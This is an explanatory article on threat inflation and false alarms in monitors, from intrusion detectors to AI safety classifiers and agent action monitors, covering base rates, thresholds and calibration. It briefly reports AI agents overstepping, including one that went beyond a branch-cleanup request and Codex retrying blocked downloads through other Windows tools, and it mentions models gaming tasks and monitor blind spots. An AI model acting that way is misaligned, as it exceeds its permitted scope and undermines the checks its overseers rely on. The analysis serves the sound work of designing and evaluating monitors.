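# Threat Inflation in AI Monitors, Anomaly Detectors and Safety Classifiers

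## What counts as threat inflation in a monitor?

Threat inflation means reporting a threat as more probable, more severe or more intentional than the evidence supports. Political scientists use the term for governments that exaggerate foreign dangers. It also applies to a monitor, meaning any person, rule, classifier or language model that watches activity and reports what looks dangerous. Network administrators have run automated monitors for decades. AI companies now use them to screen what people ask a chatbot and check what an AI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer) is about to do.

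A flag is a monitor's report that a particular case looks dangerous, and an alarm is a flag that demands a response. Frequent false alarms do not by themselves show that a monitor inflates threats. Even if a monitor estimates the danger of every case accurately, most of the cases it flags can be harmless, either because real threats are rare or because its operators want to hear about unlikely threats.

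### Kinds of monitor

The simplest monitor compares activity with a list of known bad patterns, or signatures. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* gives the example of an email with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment named "freepics.exe". A rule that looks for that filename misses the attachment if an attacker renames it "freepics2.exe".

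An anomaly detector builds a profile of normal activity over a training period of days or weeks and flags large departures from it. It can therefore detect an attack that nobody has seen before, but it also flags harmless activity that is new. NIST gives the example of a maintenance job that moves large files once a month. If the job did not run during the training period, the detector will probably flag it. The detector measures how unusual an event is, and concluding that the event is hostile takes a further inference.

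Safety classifiers sort the text that passes between people and AI models. Some, called guard models, are language models that estimate whether a request or reply is harmful.

Language models can also monitor another AI by reading its actions or reasoning. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as monitors. Each received a task and another model's solution, sometimes with the reasoning that led to it, and had to say whether the solution contained misbehaviour. In one version, the monitor also had to quote its evidence. Ordinary consumer software now includes monitors that check an AI's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that from 14 August 2026, new sessions of the company's programming agent on its Pro, Max and Team plans would run with an automated check that lets safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones.

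### Two errors and a threshold

Suppose a monitor looks at 100 cases, of which 10 are real threats.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are real threats (here 10 of 100, or 10%). The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of real threats that the monitor fails to flag (2 of 10, or 20%). The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that it flags (9 of 90, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real threats (8 of 17, or 47%).

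The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags, and it is easily confused with the share of flags that are false. In the table, the nine false alarms are 10% of the harmless cases but 53% of the flags. Yang and colleagues measured miss rates and false alarm rates on 3,010 samples, exactly half of them misbehaviour. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, would be a poor guide on a test like that to precision in daily use, where misbehaviour is presumably much rarer.

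A miss lets a threat through, and a false alarm takes up somebody's time. A long run of false alarms can also cause alarm fatigue, in which people respond more slowly or weakly to alarms after many have needed no action.

Many monitors score each case and flag it when the score passes a threshold. Signal detection theory, which radar researchers and psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s, separates two things that an error count combines. Discrimination, which the theory calls sensitivity, is how well the scores distinguish threats from harmless cases. The threshold, or criterion, is how much evidence a flag requires. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that an observer can adjust the criterion to suit the consequences of hits and false alarms. This adjustment leaves discrimination unchanged.

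In the simplest version of the theory, the scores of harmless cases form one bell curve and the scores of threats form another of the same width, somewhat higher up the scale. Discrimination is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations, written d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is one minus the miss rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For the monitor in the table, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28, so d′ is about 2.1. Only the threshold changes in the next table.

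| Threshold | Threats flagged (of 10) | Harmless cases flagged (of 90) | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Precision | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 3 | 40% | 3% | 67% | 2.1 |
| Middle | 8 | 9 | 20% | 10% | 47% | 2.1 |
| Low | 9 | 18 | 10% | 20% | 33% | 2.1 |

Lowering the threshold catches three more threats but produces fifteen more false alarms. The monitor at the bottom of the table is no better or worse at telling threats from harmless cases than the one at the top. To reduce both missed threats and false alarms, its designers would have to move the two curves further apart, by giving the monitor better evidence or improving how it uses the evidence it has.

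Working detectors show the same trade-off. *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production* describes a detector for falsified sensor readings. In one experiment, lowering its threshold from 8.5 to 7 raised false alarms from about 1.5% to 5% of runs and detection of a false inventory reading from 29% to 53%. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on the plant. In this one, a false alarm only switched off one sensor, which added 1 to 4% to costs, while an undetected attack on the energy reading added 62 to 75%.

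Yang and colleagues also found a trade-off between misses and false alarms across most of their language models. They compared different models rather than settings of one model, but the result suggests that some of the difference between "strict" and "lenient" monitors comes from an implicit threshold and has little to do with skill.

Alertness also doesn't always lower the threshold, at least in people. *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion* reports an experiment in which volunteers tried to detect a target, in some trials under threat of an electric shock. The threat raised their hit rate from 65% to 68% and their sensitivity (d′) from 1.55 to 1.66, but didn't significantly change their criterion. The effect was small and the task was perceptual, but the result is a reason not to treat vigilance and exaggeration as the same thing.

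### Calibration

A monitor can discriminate well and have a sensible threshold but still be poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities don't match observed frequencies. If a monitor scores ten cases at 10% each and one proves to be a threat, its scores match the outcome. A second monitor that scores the same ten cases at 40% each has inflated the danger, because four threats would be expected at that rate and there was only one. It may still rank every case in the same order as the first monitor, and so discriminate equally well.

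Ten cases can illustrate calibration but are too few to test it. Even if a monitor were right to give each case a 10% chance of being a threat, a batch of ten would contain no threats about 35% of the time.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example, comparing two models that predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using results from 2 million British patients. The models discriminate almost equally well. The chance that a patient who develops the disease has a higher score than one who does not is 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. Doctors traditionally intervene when the risk reaches 20%. At that threshold, QRISK2-2011 selects 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham selects 206. NICE Framingham selects nearly twice as many because its "20%" corresponds to a lower real risk than QRISK2-2011's.

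*Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* describes the extreme case, a model that discriminates perfectly but gives probabilities that are uniformly too high. Poor calibration can also understate a threat. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that guard models tend to be overconfident, but that alone is not evidence of inflation, because a classifier can be overconfident that a message is safe.

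### Three sources of false alarms

Many of a monitor's flags may be false alarms because threats are rare, because its threshold was deliberately set low, or because it misjudges cases. Only misjudgement is threat inflation in the strict sense.

Rare threats can lower a monitor's precision even when the monitor has no fault. If the monitor from the first table processes 1,000 cases instead of 100, again with 10 threats among them, it still flags 8 threats, but it also flags 99 of the 990 harmless cases. Its precision drops from 47% to 7%, although it treats each case as it did before. Bayes' rule gives the general form of this result. The sign of rarity is therefore low precision with an acceptable false alarm rate. Testers can confirm that rarity is the cause by adding known threats to the stream and checking that precision recovers with the monitor unchanged.

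A monitor does inflate threats if its stated probabilities ignore how rare real threats are. If it labeled each flag "47% likely to be real", that figure would be right on average in the first setting but far too high in the second. Van Calster and colleagues describe the medical equivalent, in which a model developed where a disease is common overestimates risk when doctors use it where the disease is less common.

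Operators may also choose a low threshold because misses do serious harm. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, imagines an animal that can use 100 calories running away to avoid losing 10,000 to a lion. Running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1%. If a noise carries exactly that chance, 99 flights in 100 are unnecessary, even though the animal has judged the risk correctly. NIST observes that many organisations make the same kind of choice in intrusion detection, accepting more false positives, and more work for analysts, in return for fewer misses. When a threshold is deliberately low, the scores are still accurate. Flagged cases with a score of 5% prove to be threats about one time in twenty, and the operators can identify the harm that made a 5% chance worth reporting. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

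Misjudgement is different because the report itself is wrong. The error may be about probability, as with NICE Framingham, or about severity, as when a monitor correctly reports that somebody broke a rule but misstates how much damage followed. It may also be about intent. NIST points out that many security incidents are not malicious, and gives the example of a person who mistypes a computer's address and tries to connect to the wrong system without authorisation. Flagging that attempt is correct, but calling it an attempted break-in over-attributes intent, which means reading hostile purpose into conduct better explained by error, confusion or excess zeal.

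AI agents raise the same problem. Anthropic attributes dangerous agent actions to overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in a file or web page) or a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own. Its classifier blocks the action whatever the cause. In one incident from the company's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of code and the agent went beyond the request. Blocking such an action does not attribute a motive to the agent, but an explanation from the monitor or a reader may attribute a worse motive than the evidence supports. Such explanations are hard to check. Yang and colleagues note that, outside controlled set-ups, it is often difficult to tell whether a model gamed its task or was merely incompetent. They kept only those examples of gaming on which two domain experts agreed.

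A single false alarm does not show that a monitor misjudged the threat, because nine in ten cases correctly scored at 10% are harmless. Showing misjudgement requires groups of cases. A monitor overstates probability if its average stated risk is higher than the share of cases that turn out to be real. It overstates severity if its ratings tend to exceed the harm that investigators later find. It overstates hostile intent if it repeatedly gives hostile explanations that the instructions and circumstances behind the conduct do not support.

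Threat inflation is harder to identify when a monitor returns only yes or no. A monitor that overestimates the probability of a threat can produce the same flags as one with a low threshold, and counting errors won't distinguish them. The monitors in *AutoMonitor-Bench* gave binary answers, so a high false alarm rate there shows that a monitor is oversensitive but not why. To investigate the cause, an evaluator needs a stated probability, or at least the wording of the report, since the same flag may come with "possible, worth checking" or "deliberate sabotage".

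### The term in the study of foreign policy

*American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* (Thrall and Cramer, 2009) gives the standard political-science definition of threat inflation, an effort by elites to create concern about a threat "beyond the scope and urgency that disinterested analysis would justify". Its main case is the American argument for invading Iraq in 2003. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, used the same case to distinguish inflation from what he calls ordinary conservatism. Any one of four signs is enough for Kaufmann to call a claim inflated: it falls outside the range that disinterested experts would find plausible, it makes worst-case assertions across a series of barely related facts, it applies a double standard that favours alarming evidence, or it relies on circular logic. He argues that the Bush administration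 reasoned circularly when it took Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence of weapons and the supposed weapons as evidence of his intentions.

Much of this applies to monitors too. Ordinary conservatism corresponds to the deliberately low threshold, and disinterested analysis corresponds to outcomes or the verdict of reviewers who have no stake in the flag. Readers can also check a language-model monitor's written reasoning for Kaufmann's signs, such as the circular argument that an action is suspicious because the agent is scheming, and that the action proves the scheming. In the case of Iraq, Kaufmann blames officials who selected and exaggerated intelligence, rather than mistakes by the intelligence agencies. Likewise, the summary written from a monitor's score may be alarmist even when the score is sound.

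The political definition's reference to elites promoting a policy does not carry over to monitors. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) distinguishes deliberate threat inflation from genuine emphasis on a threat, a distinction that depends on what speakers believe. But people can exaggerate without deceit. The Cato Institute's *High Anxiety* quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon on "hawkish biases", which lead people to see threats as more dire than an objective observer would. A monitor could acquire a similar slant from the rewards or instructions its developers give it. The definition for monitors is therefore based on the gap between the report and the evidence, not on motive.

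## Why are most alarms about rare threats false?

When real threats are rare, harmless cases outnumber them so heavily that even a small false alarm rate can produce more false flags than true ones. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with a medical test. The test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. If a million people take it, 99 of the 100 sick people test positive, but so do 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy ones. Someone with a positive result therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess much higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy.

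### Bayes' rule for alarms

The same calculation for a monitor needs the base rate b, the detection rate d (one minus the miss rate) and the false alarm rate f. Among N cases there are bN threats, and the monitor flags dbN of them. There are also (1 − b)N harmless cases, and it flags f(1 − b)N of those. Dividing the flagged threats by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

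This is Bayes' rule applied to a flag. It is easier to use as odds:

true flags / false flags = b/(1 − b) × d/f

Here b/(1 − b) is the odds that a case is a threat before the monitor checks it, and d/f is the factor by which a flag raises those odds.

Suppose a company's AI agents take a million actions, of which 100 are dangerous, and a monitor catches 90% of the dangerous ones. Both the base rate of one in 10,000 and the detection rate are assumptions. The example uses a false alarm rate of 0.4%, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports for its classifier on real traffic.

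| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,000 | 995,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 4,090 | 995,910 | 1,000,000 |

Of the monitor's 4,090 flags, 90 are correct, so its precision is about 2.2%. The monitor is still informative, because a flag raises the probability that an action is dangerous from 0.01% to 2.2%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 0.001%.

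The result depends heavily on the assumed base rate. With the same monitor, precision would be 69% if one action in 100 were dangerous, 18% at one in 1,000 and 0.2% at one in 100,000.

Fabricated citations in academic papers are a less extreme example. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that look for them and assumed a base rate of about 2%, which it treats as realistic for a publication venue. At that rate, about 16% of the best independent tool's flags would be correct. For the most aggressive tools, fewer than one in 35 flags would be correct, although those tools detected at least 87% of the fabrications. Changing the base rate between 1% and 5% barely changed the tools' ranking, because the ranking depends on the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate (d/f).

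### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Axelsson applied Bayes' rule to a small network with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. He assumed that it would produce a million audit records a day and that two attempted intrusions a day would each affect about ten records. Grouping the records into events of ten gives 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. One security officer, who probably had other duties, would answer the alarms.

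With these assumptions, the share of alarms that are real is

0.00002d / (0.00002d + 0.99998f)

Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a very low false alarm rate. At one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, or about one a day, 66% of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, the figure would still be 58%. But at one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events, there would be 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so only about 2% of alarms would be real even if the detector caught every intrusion. Axelsson doubted that anyone would still care about such alarms. He concluded that the limiting factor is how well a detector suppresses false alarms, rather than how well it recognises intrusions.

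At a given base rate, doubling the detection rate would improve precision as much as halving the false alarm rate, because only the ratio between them matters. But the detection rate cannot exceed 100%. In the million-action example, raising it from 90% to 100% would increase precision only from 2.2% to 2.4%, while halving the false alarm rate would increase precision to 4.3%. For at least half the flagged actions to be real threats, the monitor would have to flag no more than about one harmless action in 11,000.

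Axelsson calls his base rates subjective and says that future work should measure them. Precision would hardly change if the detector were judged by user and day instead of by his unit of ten records. With 24 users and two intrusions, the base rate would rise to about 8%. But each user's day contains more than 4,000 events, any of which could set off a false alarm. At one false alarm per 100,000 events, about 4% of harmless days would trigger one. Axelsson also expected faster computers to generate more audit data without a matching increase in attacks, which would lower the base rate.

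Tests of AI monitors now allow for rarity in several ways. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) reports each model's precision at an assumed base rate of 8%, an estimate of how often users make malicious requests. The paper acknowledges that this is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. It is also 800 times the rate in the million-action example. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids choosing a base rate by comparing how much misuse each monitor detects while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless conversations. It doesn't use F1, a common score that combines precision with detection, because F1 changes with the share of harmful cases in the test. The 10% limit is a fair basis for comparing monitors, but it is loose for practical use. If one conversation in 10,000 involved misuse, a monitor at that limit would raise about 1,000 false flags for every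 real case.

The choice of measure can reverse a result. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that letting a model reason before it answered improved its overall accuracy at detecting unsafe text. But when the threshold allowed only 1% of harmless text to be flagged, a fine-tuned classifier detected 40.0% of unsafe text without reasoning and 13.8% with it. The paper argues that classifiers in real use often need a false alarm rate below 1%, which makes the second comparison the relevant one for them.

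### The case for over-flagging

Low precision alone does not show that a monitor should flag less. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

Counting errors is a poor way to judge a monitor, because some errors are much worse than others. In the million-action example, a monitor that never flagged anything would make 100 errors, all missed threats, while the monitor in the table makes 4,010. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, observe that most ordinary classifiers are likely to label everything harmless when trained on data with very few threats. That is often the right answer if all errors are equally bad. They give the example of airport security, where missing a passenger with a bomb is far worse than searching an innocent one.

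Their alternative is to choose whichever action has the lower expected cost. Let p be the probability that a case is a threat, C_false the cost of flagging a harmless case and C_miss the cost of missing a threat. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of flagging is then (1 − p)C_false, and the expected cost of not flagging is pC_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

(1 − p)C_false < pC_miss

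which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a review costs 10 and a miss costs 100,000, the threshold is 10/100,010, or just under one in 10,000. For an action with exactly one chance in 10,000 of being dangerous, flagging is slightly better, with an expected cost of 9.999 compared with 10 for not flagging.

At these prices, the monitor with 2% precision is well worth using. Its 4,000 false alarms cost 40,000 and its ten misses cost 1 million, while having no monitor would cost 10 million. Catching one more threat would be worth up to 10,000 more false alarms.

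The harm from a mistake can also vary from case to case. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, imagines a bank deciding whether to refuse a credit card payment. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance, refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, and approving a payment either earns 2% of it or loses all of it. So the bank should refuse a $50 payment if the chance of fraud exceeds 23%, but a $1,000 payment if it exceeds about 4%. By the same reasoning, a monitor should need less evidence to flag the deletion of a company's database than the deletion of a temporary file.

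Evolutionary researchers use the same argument to explain why animals and people overreact. Nesse's smoke detector principle takes its name from the household alarm, whose frequent false alarms are a small price for warning of a real fire. Nesse, in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, considers an attack that costs 1,000 times as much as fleeing, rather than 100 times as in the lion example, so that 999 of every 1,000 flights at the threshold are unnecessary. (Flights from clearer signs of danger are more often justified, so the figure applies to the weakest sign worth acting on.)

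Nesse's threshold is C_false/C_miss, whereas Ling and Sheng's is C_false/(C_false + C_miss). Nesse leaves C_false out of the denominator because running uses energy even when the predator is real. Reviewing a real threat also takes time, so Nesse's version arguably fits monitors better. With a review cost of 10 and a miss cost of 100,000, it gives a threshold of exactly one in 10,000, which is negligibly different from the result of Ling and Sheng's formula.

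Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, apply the argument to human judgement. They argue that if one kind of error was consistently more harmful during evolution, natural selection should have favoured a bias toward the other kind, even if that meant more errors overall. The bias can also favour missed detections over false alarms. For example, scientists usually consider a false positive worse than a false negative, so they set their statistical tests to miss some real effects.

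In one of Haselton and Buss's studies, 217 students rated how much sexual interest various behaviours showed, such as smiling at someone at a party. Men's ratings averaged 3.70 on a seven-point scale and women's 3.39. They theorise that men tend to see more interest than there is because, over evolutionary history, missing an opportunity reduced men's reproductive success more than pursuing someone uninterested did.

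When missing a threat would do more harm than a false alarm, it can make sense to act on a small probability without believing that the probability is large. McKay and Efferson (2010) make this objection to error management theory in *The Subtleties of Error Management*. People cough a lot because coughing does little harm compared with disease, which doesn't require the body to overestimate the chance of infection. They argue that a biased belief is useful only if something prevents a creature from forming an accurate one. When an object is approaching, for instance, it is better to estimate its arrival correctly and prepare early than to believe that it will arrive sooner than it will.

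A monitor can likewise give an accurate score and leave the costs to the threshold. Inflating the score out of caution as well counts the cost of a miss twice. Suppose a monitor overstates small probabilities tenfold and its operators review every action that scores above one in 10,000. They will review actions with a real chance of danger of one in 100,000, spending 10 each time to prevent an average loss of 1. Overstating the cost of a miss would have the same effect. Ling and Sheng note that doubling the assumed base rate affects decisions in the same way as doubling that cost.

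The rule also depends on accurate cost estimates. Nesse calls it a biological version of Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies belief in God. A large enough C_miss can likewise justify flagging anything. At a cost of 100,000 per miss, a company with no monitor would lose slightly less by reviewing all million actions than by reviewing none. Reviewing the harmless actions would cost 9,999,000, while catching the harmful ones would prevent losses of 10 million. Operators who have only guessed the cost of a miss should not rely heavily on such a conclusion.

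### When flags outnumber reviews

The cost rule applies to each case separately. It assumes that the four-thousandth false alarm does as much harm as the first, that somebody reads every flag, and that reviewers stay equally attentive throughout. Attention tends to decline after many false alarms, but even if it didn't, the rule could fail if there were too few reviewers to read every flag.

Many monitors depend on human review. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents, for example, sends suspicious cases to people (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). Pramod and colleagues therefore assume a fixed limit on false positives and look for the monitor that detects the most threats within it.

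Suppose the reviewers in the million-action example can read only 500 of the 4,090 flags and pick them at random. They will find about 11 of the 100 dangerous actions (500 × 90/4,090). Another 79 remain among the unread flags, and the monitor never flagged the other ten. The whole system therefore detects 11% of the dangerous actions, not 90%, and the loss from misses rises from 1 million to 8.9 million.

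A higher threshold would now work better. The next table compares three thresholds for the same monitor, using the bell curves from the previous section (with d′ of about 3.9, which matches 90% detection and 0.4% false alarms). The lowest threshold comes from the cost rule. Costs are in millions and include reviewing false alarms.

| Threshold | Threats flagged | False flags | Threats found, all flags read | Cost | Threats found, 500 read at random | Cost |
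|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 24,600 | 98 | 0.5 | 2 | 9.8 |
| Middle | 90 | 4,000 | 90 | 1.0 | 11 | 8.9 |
| High | 73 | 427 | 73 | 2.7 | 73 | 2.7 |

The lowest threshold has the lowest total cost when reviewers are unlimited, but the highest when they can review only 500 flags. Real scores will not follow bell curves exactly, but the reversal does not depend on the precise shape. Once reviewers are fully occupied, a false alarm costs more than the 10 spent on reading it, because it takes the place of another flag. At the middle threshold, a randomly chosen flag has a 2.2% chance of revealing a threat worth 100,000. Each wasted review therefore gives up about 2,200 on average, so the C_false of 10 in the cost rule was too low by a factor of 220.

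Reviewers could also keep the low threshold and read only the 500 flags with the highest scores, where they would find the same 73 threats as with the high threshold. This requires scores that rank cases well, so it can't be done with a monitor that outputs only yes or no.

Reviewing the remaining flags later may not help, because some harm can't be undone. Pramod and colleagues give the example of stolen data. They counted the messages between an agent's first commitment to something harmful and the completion of the attacker's goal. The median was ten when a user had split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, and two when the attack came through a compromised tool. A flag reviewed only after the attacker has succeeded is little better than a miss.

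Over-flagging is much easier to justify when the response to a flag is automatic and causes little disruption. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. If every block ended the session, an agent taking 200 harmless actions would have about a 55% chance of being stopped by mistake, assuming a false alarm rate of 0.4% and independent errors. Anthropic involves a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

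## What has intrusion detection found?

Axelsson's calculation implied that most intrusion alarms would be false. Security teams have since recorded what their detectors flag in daily use, with more mixed results. Many alarms are correctly triggered by activity that looks like an attack but is innocent, and many others by real attacks that failed.

### How an anomaly detector works

The designers of an anomaly detector first choose what it will measure, such as how much data a server sends or which machines an account logs in to. During the training period, the detector summarises these measurements in a profile, often as an average and a standard deviation. It then scores each new measurement x by its distance from the average:

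z = (x − average) / standard deviation

The detector flags any score above a threshold, such as 3. When there is no quantity to measure, it can flag a combination it has not seen before, such as an account's first login to a particular machine.

Suppose a server sends about 2 GB every hour, except at 2 a.m., when a backup sends 50 GB. The daily average is 4 GB an hour, with a standard deviation of about 9.6 GB. A detector that flags any hour more than 3 standard deviations from this average will flag the backup every night, at 4.8, but miss a thief who raises the 3 p.m. total to 20 GB, at 1.7. A separate profile for each hour corrects both errors. If traffic at 3 p.m. normally has a standard deviation of 0.5 GB, 20 GB is 36 standard deviations above average, while the backup is close to the average for its own hour.

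In a simulated company network, Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, found that profiles that did not account for the hour falsely flagged nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 suspicious surges in data copying. More specific profiles, including some for each user, table and hour, caught 29 of 39 large data thefts with no extra false alarms, but Canale designed them after seeing which attacks the other detectors had missed.

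Even a good profile shows only that an event is unusual, and many harmless events are unusual too. If harmless measurements follow a bell curve, about one in 32,000 will fall 4 or more standard deviations above the average by chance. A detector that flags these and makes a million harmless measurements a day would raise about 32 false alarms daily. On real networks, new employees, software releases and reorganisations cause more false alarms.

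Canale also tried the detectors on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include activity by a red team (testers who act as attackers). The red team's logins resembled the many harmless logins by people using a machine for the first time. Detectors that flag new behaviour raised 32,000 alerts a day.

### Laboratory results and daily use

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why researchers had published so many anomaly detectors based on machine learning while network operators used so few. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding meaningful new ones. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary email, but an anomaly detector often has examples only of normal activity. Treating everything else as suspicious assumes that those examples cover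 all normal activity, and network traffic varies too much for that to be true. They also described a "semantic gap" between finding an abnormal event and telling an operator what it means.

Laboratory tests can hide these problems. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from four leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. They found the base-rate fallacy fully present in 10% of the papers. Each of the ten mistakes affected at least 17% of the papers when partial cases were included. Of the 49 researchers behind these papers who answered a survey, 77% agreed that the base-rate fallacy occurs frequently in security papers.

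Other mistakes were more widespread. Unrepresentative data affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and more than half relied on laboratory tests alone or used unsuitable performance measures. Arp and colleagues showed how much the choice of data can matter by testing Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps. Drebin caught 96% of the malicious apps when they came from Chinese stores and the harmless ones came from Google's store, but only 85% when both kinds came from Google's store. Overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were harmless. Drebin had partly learned to recognise where apps came from, since the web address of Google's store was one of its five strongest signs that an app was harmless.

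Similar shortcuts can make a detector extremely confident in a false alarm. Canale tested MalConv, a classifier that reads a program's raw bytes, and found that it distinguished malware from harmless programs almost perfectly when the harmless ones were built with familiar tools. But it gave a malware score above 0.999 to 18% of harmless programs built with unfamiliar tools. If those scores are read as probabilities, this is a clear case of threat inflation.

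Evidence from working security teams is still scarce. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 core studies of AI systems that filter or rank security alerts (the field's usual word for flags), and only a small subset included such evidence.

### What security teams find in their alerts

Many organisations have a security operations centre, a team that monitors their networks and investigates alerts. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who worked in such centres, then interviewed 21 workers from seven centres, five of them in the UK. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often reported security events that had not happened, and two disagreed.

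The paper's title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the centre's alarms were false positives. This one person's estimate implies a precision of 1% and doesn't give the false alarm rate. *CORTEX* (2025), which presents a system of AI agents for sorting alerts, nevertheless cites the paper for the claim that "empirical studies" report false-positive rates approaching 99%.

The interviewees used "false positive" for two things. One was an alert with no security event behind it. For example, a customer of one centre sold a product called a "drop table", and every sale set off an alert because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use. The other was what one interviewee called a benign trigger, an alert that correctly matches its rule although the activity has a legitimate purpose. For example, one set of rules looks for vulnerable versions of Java, which many companies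 knowingly run. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the 99% were benign triggers.

An alert triggered by benign activity can still be accurate, depending on what it claims. For example, it may correctly report that a computer runs a vulnerable version of Java, but it would inflate the threat if it said an attacker was exploiting that computer. People can also contribute to excess alerts. Some interviewees said that analysts who monitor other companies' networks feel pressure to pass on every suspicious alert because they fear fines or looking incompetent.

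*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, measured how common each kind of alert was at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The center's network monitor produced 115.6 million alerts between April 2018 and July 2022, with daily totals from 24,000 to 134,000. About 0.01% related to successful attacks. In the data from 2020 onwards, at least 49% of alerts were benign triggers and at least 27% were attempted attacks that failed. The researchers could not determine the cause of the remaining 24%.

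The monitor's precision therefore depends on what counts as a threat. It is about 0.01% if only successful attacks count, but at least 27% if failed attempts count too. An alert about a failed attack is right about hostile intent, and exaggerates only if it reports a successful break-in. Intent can also be hard to judge. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the centre's automatic blocking system.

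Despite their large number, the network alerts failed to reveal four of the 11 successful attacks during the period. The team learned about those four from account owners or other sources. Another attack, in which somebody used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, produced one relevant alert on a day with 24,921 alerts. These figures come from a single research centre with an unusually open network, and they exclude alerts from software on individual computers.

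*Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that detection rules cause significantly more work when they match very general characteristics or don't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. One security operations centre applied the paper's design principles and reduced its workload without losing coverage.

### AI agents that look like attackers

AI coding agents have recently become a source of benign triggers. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers*, published in July 2026, analyses a week of data from Windows computers running the security company's software. The software's rules are meant to catch attackers, but coding agents were setting them off. Measured by the number of computers affected, rules against stealing credentials accounted for 56.2% of the blocks on agents' activity, and rules against running suspicious commands or programs accounted for 28.8%.

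In one case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official website using certutil, a Windows certificate-management program that attackers often misuse to download files. A rule blocked it. After several more attempts, Codex switched to another Windows program, and another rule blocked that. Sophos observes that changing methods after a block used to distinguish a human attacker from a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely. In another case, a browsing add-on for Anthropic's Claude Code decrypted the browser's stored credentials. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless but still thinks the detection was justified.

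The percentages show which rules the agents set off, but not how often. Calculating a false alarm rate would require the number of harmless agent actions that were not flagged. Sophos, which sells the detector, describes the data as a "first-pass, short signal dump" and says the change is not yet large.

Even so, the examples show how a rule can become less informative even if nobody edits it. Suppose a rule fires in one of every 100,000 harmless sessions. AI agents then start running 10% of sessions, and the rule fires in one of every 1,000 of their harmless sessions. The overall false alarm rate rises to about 11 in 100,000, so each flag multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by only about one-eleventh of the earlier factor. If the alert keeps its old severity label, the label inflates the threat.

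Measuring how well a detector ranks cases may not reveal this problem. Canale trained a malware classifier on three months of files and tested it on files from the next eleven months. The classifier still ranked malware above harmless files almost perfectly, but a threshold that was supposed to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another.

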